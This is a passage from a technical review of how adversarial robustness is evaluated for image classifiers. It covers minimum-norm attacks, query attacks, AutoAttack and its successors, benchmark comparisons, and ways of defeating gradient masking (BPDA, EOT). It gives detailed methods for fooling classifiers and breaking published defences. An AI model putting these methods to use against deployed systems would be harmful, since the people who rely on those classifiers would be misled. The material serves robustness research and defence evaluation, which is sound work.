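Durgule then followed a single PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images per model, recording the loss, the step at which the model first erred, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 when they point the same way). The loss levelled off before the twentieth step. The ordinary model usually failed after the first step. The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with final average losses only 0.052 apart, although their robust accuracies at 0.2 differ by almost 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves don't reliably show how robust a model is, but that the step of first failure clearly separates the models.

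The comparison does not support the conclusion about loss. The curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two models have nearly the same robust accuracy, so the curves should be similar. The 60-point gap exists only at 0.2. The claim about the step of first failure has a similar weakness. According to the table, about 85% of the images that the first adversarially trained model classifies correctly withstand the attack at 0.1, compared with 89% for the second, so the shares that survive all 20 steps should also be close.

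At the first step, the average gradient similarity was 0.758 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The two models are about equally robust at the budget tested, so steady gradients are a poor guide to robustness, at least for this small network. The study's abstract nevertheless describes the two models' alignment patterns as similar.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

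PGD answers whether an attack succeeds within one budget. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The best-known example is the Carlini-Wagner attack. For a target class $t$ and logits $f(x')_i$, its l2 version solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|x'-x\|_2^2+c\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}f(x')_i-f(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big),\qquad x'=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(u)+1\big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. With $\kappa=0$, the second is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target, and zero otherwise. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit leads by $\kappa$. The attack searches over $u$ instead of the pixels because $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so every $u$ gives valid pixel values without clipping.

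The constant $c$ sets how much weight the attack gives to success relative to keeping the change small. If $c$ is too small, the image hardly changes and the attack fails, but if it is too large, the search moves too quickly towards the target class and changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore looks for the smallest $c$ that works by repeatedly halving the range. When Carlini and Wagner compared possible objectives, they tried 20 values of $c$ per image with 10,000 gradient steps for each, so this kind of search can take far more computation than PGD.

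They compared seven candidates for the second term on MNIST, with randomly chosen target classes. The logit difference in the formula always succeeded, with an average l2 change of 3.47. Three candidates that used probabilities instead of logits failed on about half the images. The paper's table shows that cross-entropy also succeeded every time, with an average change of 4.35, although the text calls it the worst of the seven.

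On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack needed an average change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class, about a third of the usual budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, this is less than one brightness level per value, so rounding to whole levels can undo the attack. When it did, they adjusted single pixels. The l-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows. For their l-infinity version, they therefore replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, which they lowered by 10% each time all changes had fallen below it.

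DeepFool works in steps until the predicted class changes. At each step it treats the network as linear, computes the image's distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves the image to the nearest boundary. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's l2 length and took 1.1 seconds each to compute. Those from the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds. DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. When Carlini and Wagner ran it on their own CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations had an average l2 length of 0.85, five times that of their own attack.

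The fast minimum-norm attack of Pintor and colleagues combines PGD with a changing budget. It takes a gradient step on the logit difference, projects the result into the current ball and clips the pixels. If the image now fools the model, the attack shrinks the ball slightly; otherwise, it enlarges the ball. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it uses the linear formula to set the new radius to the perturbation's current size plus the margin divided by the appropriate norm of the gradient. The search moves back and forth across the boundary, with smaller and smaller steps, towards a nearby point on it. In *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version, the attack starts with no limit on the radius so that the first steps can search freely.

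### From perturbation sizes to a robustness curve

For each image, a minimum-norm attack gives the size $d_i$ of the smallest successful perturbation it finds, with $d_i=0$ if the model already gets the unaltered image wrong. The measured robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images with $d_i>\varepsilon$. If five images have sizes 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, accuracy is 80% with no perturbation, 60% at a budget of 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and zero from 0.9 onwards. One run of the attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each budget. Papers often report the median size, which *AttackBench* (2024) describes as the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

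Dong and colleagues also draw such curves for fixed-budget attacks by searching for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which the attack succeeds on each image. Every point on either kind of curve is an upper bound on robust accuracy. If a minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation of size 0.55 but misses one of size 0.45, the image wrongly counts as robust at 0.5. A fixed-budget attack can use the full 0.5 and doesn't need to find the smallest perturbation, so it may do better at the budget a claim specifies.

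### Attacks without gradients

Adversarial examples made on a substitute model transfer best when the substitute is similar to the target. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 50.0% accuracy when seven-step PGD used the model's own gradients, 64.2% when PGD used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when PGD used a version trained on ordinary images. Accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, so a test using only examples from the ordinarily trained version would have made the model look almost invulnerable.

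Several methods make adversarial examples more likely to transfer by keeping the search from relying too much on the substitute model. According to Dong and colleagues, one method keeps part of the direction from previous steps, and another computes gradients on randomly resized and padded versions of the image. The Carlini-Wagner attack can use a larger $\kappa$, which produces examples that the substitute misclassifies with more confidence.

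Transferred examples can also show that a white-box test was too weak. Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made with its own gradients, but 19.6% of those made with the gradients of an ordinarily trained network. A white-box attacker could have used the transferred examples too, so the 17.9% figure understated the network's vulnerability.

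In a query attack on a model that returns probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss and estimate its slope for one pixel value by raising and lowering that value slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+h\,e_i)-L(x-h\,e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only value $i$ and $h$ is small. A full gradient for one CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries this way. Attacks such as NES and SPSA save queries by changing all values at once in random directions and averaging the results, and then take steps much as PGD does. Others first compute a gradient on a substitute model and use queries to correct it. Square Attack makes no gradient estimate at all and simply keeps random changes that help.

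If the model returns only the predicted class, a small change to the image usually leaves the answer the same and gives the attacker no information about the slope. The Boundary attack therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies. It moves randomly along the boundary between classes and keeps the steps that bring the image closer to the original while the answer stays wrong. Attacks that use only the predicted class can be nearly as effective as those that use probabilities. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, HopSkipJump, which uses only the class, came within 0.06 of Square Attack, which uses probabilities, on the paper's robustness measure for both models tested, although again on tabular data.

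Dong and colleagues found that defences that add randomness are generally more robust to query attacks than other defences, probably because random variation between two answers can hide the small difference the attacker is trying to measure. An attacker who can make more queries can average away some of this noise, so robust accuracy under query attack means little without the number of queries allowed.

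## Testing with a pool of attacks

Two attacks can reduce a model's accuracy by the same amount but succeed on different images. Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, attack A breaks images 1 to 4, and attack B breaks images 3 to 6. The model's robust accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but 40% under a pool of the two, because only images 7 to 10 withstand both.

The pooling rule counts an image as robust only if every attack in the pool fails on it. For $m$ attacks that choose perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$,

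$$\text{accuracy under the pool}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model classifies } x_i+\delta_j(x_i)\text{ as }y_i\big].$$

The attacks have to be compared image by image, because taking the lower of the two overall accuracies in the example would still give 60%. The pool's result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and adding an attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

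### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which became the standard pool. PGD results depended heavily on the step size and loss that each evaluator chose, so Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody has to tune. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with two different losses, then a minimum-norm attack called FAB, then the gradient-free Square Attack.

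Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, and each move combines 75% of a new projected gradient step with 25% of the previous move. A run of 100 steps has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The first interval is the longest so that the search can explore the ball before refining the result.

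Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness, using the same number of steps and restarts for every attack. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models where PGD did best with an extreme step size of $2\varepsilon$ throughout. Such large steps amount to a partly informed random search, so their success suggests that the gradients of these models were misleading.

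The first Auto-PGD run uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero on a very confident model, as Carlini and Wagner found with defensive distillation. With logits $z_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

All the terms shrink as $p_y$ approaches 1 and every other $p_i$ approaches 0. If the true class's logit exceeds another class's by 11, the other class has a probability of at most about $e^{-11}$, or 0.00002. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no prediction but reduces this bound to about $10^{-48}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model trained with a method for controlling level sets, the surfaces on which a network's output is constant. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left this model with 79.67% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 81.30%,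 but the full pool reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective.

The other Auto-PGD run uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the true class has logit 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is $-(5-3)/(5-1)=-0.5$. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at $-0.5$. The plain logit difference would grow from 2 to 2,000. The loss becomes positive only when the model makes an error.

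AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which aims at one wrong class $t$ at a time:

$$-\,\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

The denominator changes because, with the old one, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal. The loss would then stay at $-1$ and its gradient would be zero. The attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version gave lower accuracy than an untargeted one with five restarts, by as much as 12.48 points.

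FAB moves step by step towards a linear approximation of the boundary, much as DeepFool does. Considering all classes at once would require a gradient for every class at every step. That is too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack again uses nine targets, one at a time.

Square Attack tries random changes to squares of pixels, and the squares become smaller as the search goes on. It does not use gradients, so a defence that only spoils gradients does not stop it.

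In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) counted the passes through the network that each part needs for one image. A forward pass computes the logits and a backward pass computes a gradient.

| Order | Attack | Settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps, untargeted | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, DLR | 100 steps for each of 9 targets | 900 | 900 |
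| 3 | FAB | 100 steps for each of 9 targets | 1,827 | 900 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

An image needs all 9,727 passes only if it withstands every attack. The attacks run in sequence, and each receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Apart from random variation, the order affects the amount of computation but not the result. The attack that needs the least computation goes first, so for a weak model, most images are broken before the 5,000 queries of Square Attack begin.

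### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same image. For 48 of them, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight.

The table shows five CIFAR-10 models with l-infinity budgets of 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost equal. The first two use adversarial training, one with extra unlabelled images and the other with a penalty that makes the loss more linear near each image. Adversarial interpolation trains on perturbed images with adjusted labels. The k-winners-take-all model keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its output jump as the image changes. The last model replaces the usual cross-entropy loss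 and uses no adversarial training.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Claimed (%) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy (%) | Auto-PGD, DLR (%) | FAB (%) | Square (%) | Pool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Local linearity | 86.28 | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 37.54 | 38.99 | 66.88 | 36.45 |
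| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Replaced training loss | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The local-linearity model is the one exception, and its measured accuracy is only 0.03 points above the claimed figure. Its designers had tested it with a form of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy almost as much with at most 1,900 gradient computations.

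Testing adversarial interpolation with cross-entropy alone would have seemed to confirm its claimed accuracy of 68.7% under attack, but the true figure is at most 36.45%. FAB broke no images for the k-winners-take-all model, but Square Attack broke about three quarters of those the model had classified correctly. Some comparisons with published figures are inexact because a few papers measured accuracy on only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models. Neither problem could plausibly account for a drop as large as the one for adversarial interpolation.

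Melis, Scionis and colleagues write in *Less is more?* that researchers have not explored enough what each part of AutoAttack contributes. The 2020 results suggest that each part's contribution depends on the defence. On the model trained with extra unlabelled images, the other three attacks together broke only one image in 10,000 that Auto-PGD with DLR had missed. Auto-PGD with DLR was also the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best one on any model. But on MNIST, Square Attack was the best or joint best on all nine models.

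Croce and Hein used a modified pool for randomised defences, which can give different answers to the same image. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at every step, and Square Attack kept a change only if it helped on average over 20 evaluations. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again. All nine tests gave lower accuracy than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 percentage points. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoAttackFix* that the public code decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single evaluation, so one chance misclassification can end the search on an image that the model would usually still classify correctly.

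### What a fixed pool misses

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences but do not call it the ultimate attack. When they ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts on 500 images, the k-winners-take-all model's accuracy fell to 8.0%. The standard pool had therefore overstated the model's robustness by about ten points, although its estimate was already 34 points below the claimed figure.

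In September 2021 the developers added automatic checks that warn when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. The 2020 results suggest that a mostly zero gradient, as in the level-set model, is a warning sign, and so is a gradient-free attack that beats the gradient-based ones, as with k-winners-take-all.

A defence can also raise its AutoAttack score without triggering a warning. RobustBench lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy demonstrated by any attack. In April 2026, its l-infinity ranking for CIFAR-100 had 38 models, and the two figures differed for only four. Three of the differences were about 0.1 points or less. The fourth was for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an existing adversarially trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features.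 AutoAttack measured 44.78% for MeanSparse and 42.67% for the original network, an apparent gain of 2.1 points. Auto-PGD then reduced MeanSparse to 42.25% when the attacker replaced the added operation with a smooth stand-in while computing gradients (a technique called BPDA). The original network's lowest known accuracy is 42.66%, so the results no longer show a gain. RobustBench has a column for warnings about potentially unreliable AutoAttack results, but it contains none for MeanSparse.

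This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a laboratory tries twenty variants of a defence, all of them actually equally robust, and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score. It will tend to pick the variant on which the four attacks miss the most adversarial examples. Any fixed public test is open to this kind of selection, and the same score becomes weaker evidence of robustness as more designers use the test during development. The close agreement for the other models in the ranking is reassuring only to the extent that someone has attacked them by other means.

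Some designers now build their own pools for this reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a module to existing robust models that classifies an image by its distance to class centres, which are partly recalculated for each batch of images. Wang warns that standard gradient attacks would overstate this design's robustness, and therefore runs Auto-PGD on two smoother substitute models, tests the resulting images on the defended model, and also attacks that model directly with Square Attack. Accuracy was 0.4 to 5.6 points higher than the original models' in all eleven comparisons. However, Wang designed both the defence and the test, and examples made on substitutes may miss weaknesses of the real model. Most of the gains are also about as large as the one that MeanSparse lost.

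### Automatic pools and better targets

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes AutoAE, a program that chooses attacks automatically. It starts with an empty pool and a list of candidate attacks. In each round, it adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. For example, it adds an attack that breaks 40 of 100 images in 50 steps before one that breaks 45 in 100 steps. In the next round, it counts only the images the first attack failed to break. The program stops when no candidate breaks any more images or the total number of steps reaches a limit.

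An image can count as broken only once, so each attack adds less to a large pool than to a small one. The researchers use this property to prove that AutoAE's pool breaks at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, as many images as the best possible pool with the same number of steps. If the best pool could break half of the images, AutoAE's pool is guaranteed to break only about 32%. The guarantee applies only to the model and images used to build the pool.

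The practical results are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues built one pool for l-infinity and one for l2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences. For all but one defence, the measured robust accuracy was at least as low as with earlier pools, and for 29 it was lower than any previously known figure.

An earlier automatic method, Composite Adversarial Attacks (2021), chains attacks so that each starts from the output of the one before. Whenever the accumulated changes exceed the budget, it returns the perturbation to the allowed set. It searches for chains that have a high success rate and few steps. The user must set the chain length and choose from a range of chains that trade off these two goals. Liu and colleagues report that AutoAE built stronger pools in less computing time than this method.

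Other methods save time by choosing which images to keep attacking. Adaptive Auto Attack, by Ye Liu and coauthors, stops attacking images that seem too hard to break. Its abstract reports that the attack reduced the accuracy of all of the nearly 50 defended models tested further than existing methods did, with about a tenth of the steps on average.

MALT, the attack of Melamed and colleagues, changes only the choice of target classes. The nine wrong classes with the highest logits need not be the easiest to reach, because the logit of a class further behind may rise faster as the image changes. MALT therefore ranks classes by the same linear estimate of l2 distance to the boundary that DeepFool uses:

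$$d_j=\frac{z_y-z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_j\|_2}.$$

If a class's logit is 2 below the correct class's and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 2. A class whose logit is 6 below, with a gradient difference of length 6, is at distance 1, so it is the better target. MALT calculates $d_j$ once, at the original image, for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, and then uses Auto-PGD with the DLR loss to target the nine nearest. On two ImageNet photographs that AutoAttack had failed to break, MALT succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

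Across nine robust models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke. It lowered measured accuracy by 0 to 0.07 points below AutoAttack's figure, or at most seven images per model. The main benefit is speed. For an image that withstands every attack, MALT needs 1,900 passes and AutoAttack needs 9,727. In practice, MALT ran 3.4 to 5.2 times faster.

MALT achieves this by leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which is reasonable for the adversarially trained models in the study. Leaving out Square Attack would be a mistake for a defence like k-winners-take-all, because both Auto-PGD runs left that model with much higher accuracy than Square Attack did. MALT also offers little benefit on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes.

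### How code and computing budget change the result

How well an attack works also depends on its implementation. *AttackBench* compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. The paper reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown by dataset adds up to 650. Each attack was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. *AttackBench* kept the best adversarial example from the whole run, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

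The benchmark uses a pool of all the tested attacks as its standard. For each image, it takes the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, and from these sizes it draws a curve of accuracy against budget. Let $S_{\text{pool}}$ be the area under this curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, the budget at which the pool breaks every image, and let $S_{\text{attack}}$ be the area under a single attack's curve over the same range. With clean accuracy $\rho$, the attack's score is

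$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-S_{\text{pool}}}.$$

A score of 100% means the attack did as well as the whole pool, and 0% means it broke nothing up to $\varepsilon_0$. If $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ is 0.9 and the areas are 0.36 for the attack and 0.30 for the pool, the score is $0.54/0.60=90\%$.

In the l-infinity tests, targeted Auto-PGD came first on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack averaged 100% across the models, which supports using a pool. But the same attack's score could vary widely between libraries. Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) scored about 26%. ART defaulted to five random starts instead of one, and the extra starts used up the allowed passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations.

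On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% under l-infinity, compared with 97% for the version in the AdvLib library. The researchers noticed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The loss may not be the whole explanation, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10. In the 2020 study, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy also came within 3.4 points of the full pool on an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

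In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues use these results to argue that researchers should check an attack's code before trusting it. They say published comparisons of attacks are unreliable because papers use different models and measures, libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get far more computation than others. The paper summarises *AttackBench*, so it adds no independent evidence.

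The scores also depend on the limit of 2,000 passes. Most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack search for much longer by default, so the researchers had to shorten the search. Its l-infinity version then scored 62.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the single-step FGSM's 62.9%. This ranking is useful to someone with limited computing time, but it does not show which attack would find smaller perturbations without the limit.

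## Why a failed attack can mislead

An attack can miss adversarial examples because the model's gradients give the search no useful direction. In gradient masking, a defence spoils the gradients this way without removing the adversarial examples. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways to spoil a gradient, such as making it too small or too noisy, or pointing it in the wrong direction.

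### A preprocessor that rounds pixels

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, before classification. The designer hopes that small perturbations will disappear in the rounding. The rounding function,

$$g(v)=\tfrac17\,\mathrm{round}(7v),$$

is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every stair and undefined at the edges between them. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss at the input contains this slope as a factor, so it is zero for almost every image. PGD then adds a step of length zero and stays where it started, however many steps it takes.

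Adversarial examples remain after rounding because a small change can move a value near a rounding edge to a neighbouring level. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move any value within 0.031 of an edge, which is about 44% of values if they are spread evenly. Each move changes the classifier's input by 0.143, more than four times the budget. Rounding therefore removes the perturbation from some values and enlarges it on others.

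Suppose a linear classifier has weights $(3,-1,2)$, and its input $(0.23,\ 0.20,\ 0.45)$ is rounded to the nearest sevenths, $(2/7,\ 1/7,\ 3/7)$, where the margin is 0.30. The threshold between rounding to $1/7$ and rounding to $2/7$ is about 0.214. Lowering the first value by 0.016 and raising the second by the same amount moves both across this threshold, so the rounded input becomes $(1/7,\ 2/7,\ 3/7)$. The margin then falls by $4/7$ to $-0.27$, and the classifier errs.

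### Shattered gradients and BPDA

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish three kinds of masking that follow from a defence's design. Gradients are shattered if they are missing or incorrect, because of a non-differentiable operation such as rounding or because of numerical instability. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which needs a smooth function $s$ that behaves roughly like the troublesome part $g$:

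1. Run the altered image through the real defence, including $g$, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the output of $g$.
3. Carry this gradient back to the pixels using the slope of $s$ instead of the slope of $g$.
4. Take a PGD step, return to the allowed set and repeat. Judge success on the real defence.

Many preprocessors change an image only slightly, so $g(x)\approx x$ and $s$ can be the identity function, whose slope is 1. The approximation at a point $\hat x$ is then

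$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)),y\big)\Big|_{x=\hat x}\ \approx\ \nabla_u L\big(f(u),y\big)\Big|_{u=g(\hat x)}.$$

In the rounding example, BPDA gives the attacker the classifier's own weights as the gradient of the margin. With steps of 0.01, the attack lowers the first and third values and raises the second:

| Step | Values | Rounded values, in sevenths | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23, 0.20, 0.45 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.30 |
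| 1 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.44 | 2, 1, 3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.22, 0.43 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.27 |

The first step leaves the loss unchanged, but it moves the values towards the edges, and the second step carries two of them across.

The substitution should affect only the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because each BPDA step is slightly wrong, the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

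Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, shatters gradients by turning each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. With $l$ levels, entry $k$ is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, the attackers replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with the ramp $\min(\max(v-k/l,\,0),\,1)$, which has a nonzero slope wherever the entry is 1.

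### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an input. A gradient is then correct for only one set of choices, and a perturbation that works for that set may fail on the next. Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that resizes a 299-by-299 photograph to a random size below 331, then pads it to 331 by 331 at a random position, which allows 12,528 combinations. They tested attacks on a few fixed combinations and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible".

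Expectation over transformation (EOT) doesn't need to try every combination. At each step, the attacker draws $k$ random transformations $t_1,\dots,t_k$ from the defence's own distribution, computes a gradient for each and moves along the average:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t}\big[L(f(t(x)),y)\big]=\mathbb E_{t}\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_j(x)),y\big).$$

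Averaging the gradient over many random draws mostly cancels the parts that depend on a single draw and keeps the direction that harms the model under most draws. The attacker makes new draws at each step, so the perturbation can't overfit to one set of draws.

Stochastic activation pruning is a defence that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Expectation over transformation (EOT), with ten gradients per step, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. Accuracy stayed below 10% even when the attackers counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten trials.

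Carlini and colleagues recommend first attacking a randomised defence with its random choices fixed. If the attack still fails, the cause is something other than the randomness, probably an error in the attack.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence may run a network many times in a loop before it classifies the image. The gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per pass. If each of 50 passes halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and if each pass doubles the gradient, it grows by the same factor.

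PixelDefend is a purification defence, meaning that it processes the input to remove any perturbation. A generative model loops over the pixels, adjusting the image towards the most probable one nearby. The designers considered an attack on the whole system impractical because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. Since the purified image resembles the input, Athalye and colleagues could use BPDA to replace the loop with the identity function on the backward pass. Later purification defences that use diffusion models also compute their output in many passes.

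Another remedy, reparameterisation, searches over a different variable. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and computes gradients through $f(h(z))$. For Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the closest picture that a trained generator $G$ can produce, the natural choice is $G$ itself. The attack then solves

$$\min_z\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,A(G(z)),$$

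where $A$ is small when the classifier errs.

On MNIST, this attack always found an adversarial picture, with an average perturbation 1.46 times as large as an undefended classifier required. However, these pictures did not fool the working version of Defense-GAN, because its search for the closest picture is imprecise and altered them. BPDA succeeded against the working version on 45% of images. The theory behind Defense-GAN therefore failed, but its imperfect implementation still stopped the known attacks on more than half of the images.

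### The nine defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The table shows the claimed accuracy and the accuracy under attack for five of the seven.

| Defence | Dataset | Main remedy | Claimed (%) | Remaining (%) |
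|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 50 | 0 |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 80 | 30 |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 46 | 9 |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | over 95 | 55 |

The input transformations include bit-depth reduction (the rounding in the example above), JPEG compression, and random changes that need both remedies. The 30% that remained for thermometer encoding with adversarial training came from the adversarial training, which kept 47% without the encoding in the same study. The encoded model learned less because it had trained against a weaker attack.

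The remaining two of the seven are stochastic activation pruning and a detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's neighbours are distributed around it. The detector's designers did not intend it as a defence, but they had reported that an attack aimed at it never succeeded. Yet when attackers ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that ordinary networks misclassify with high confidence, it passed 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

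The two defences without masked gradients both used adversarial training. The attacks did not refute the results of Mądry and colleagues. Cascade adversarial training, which also trains on examples made against an earlier model, had a reported accuracy of 16% under attack at a smaller perturbation budget of 0.015, and these attacks lowered it to 15%.

Peer review and the designers' own white-box tests missed large errors in this sample, but nine papers from one conference can't give a reliable failure rate for the whole field. Only four of the nine defences had complete public code, so some of the figures are for reconstructions. Carlini and colleagues note that rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

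### Defensive distillation

An earlier case shows how saturated outputs can mask gradients. Defensive distillation trains one network with its logits divided by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, then trains a second network in the same way on the first network's output probabilities. The second network classifies inputs at $T=1$. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that this reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%. They attributed the reduction to gradients smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$.

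During training, the second network's logits are divided by $T$, so it has to produce logits about $T$ times larger to reach the same confidence. At test time the division is removed, and the network is so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy nearly vanishes. For a correct prediction, the gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the predicted class's lead in logits. Since $e^{-69}\approx10^{-30}$, increasing that lead by 69 can account for the whole $10^{30}$-fold reduction without moving the boundary between classes.

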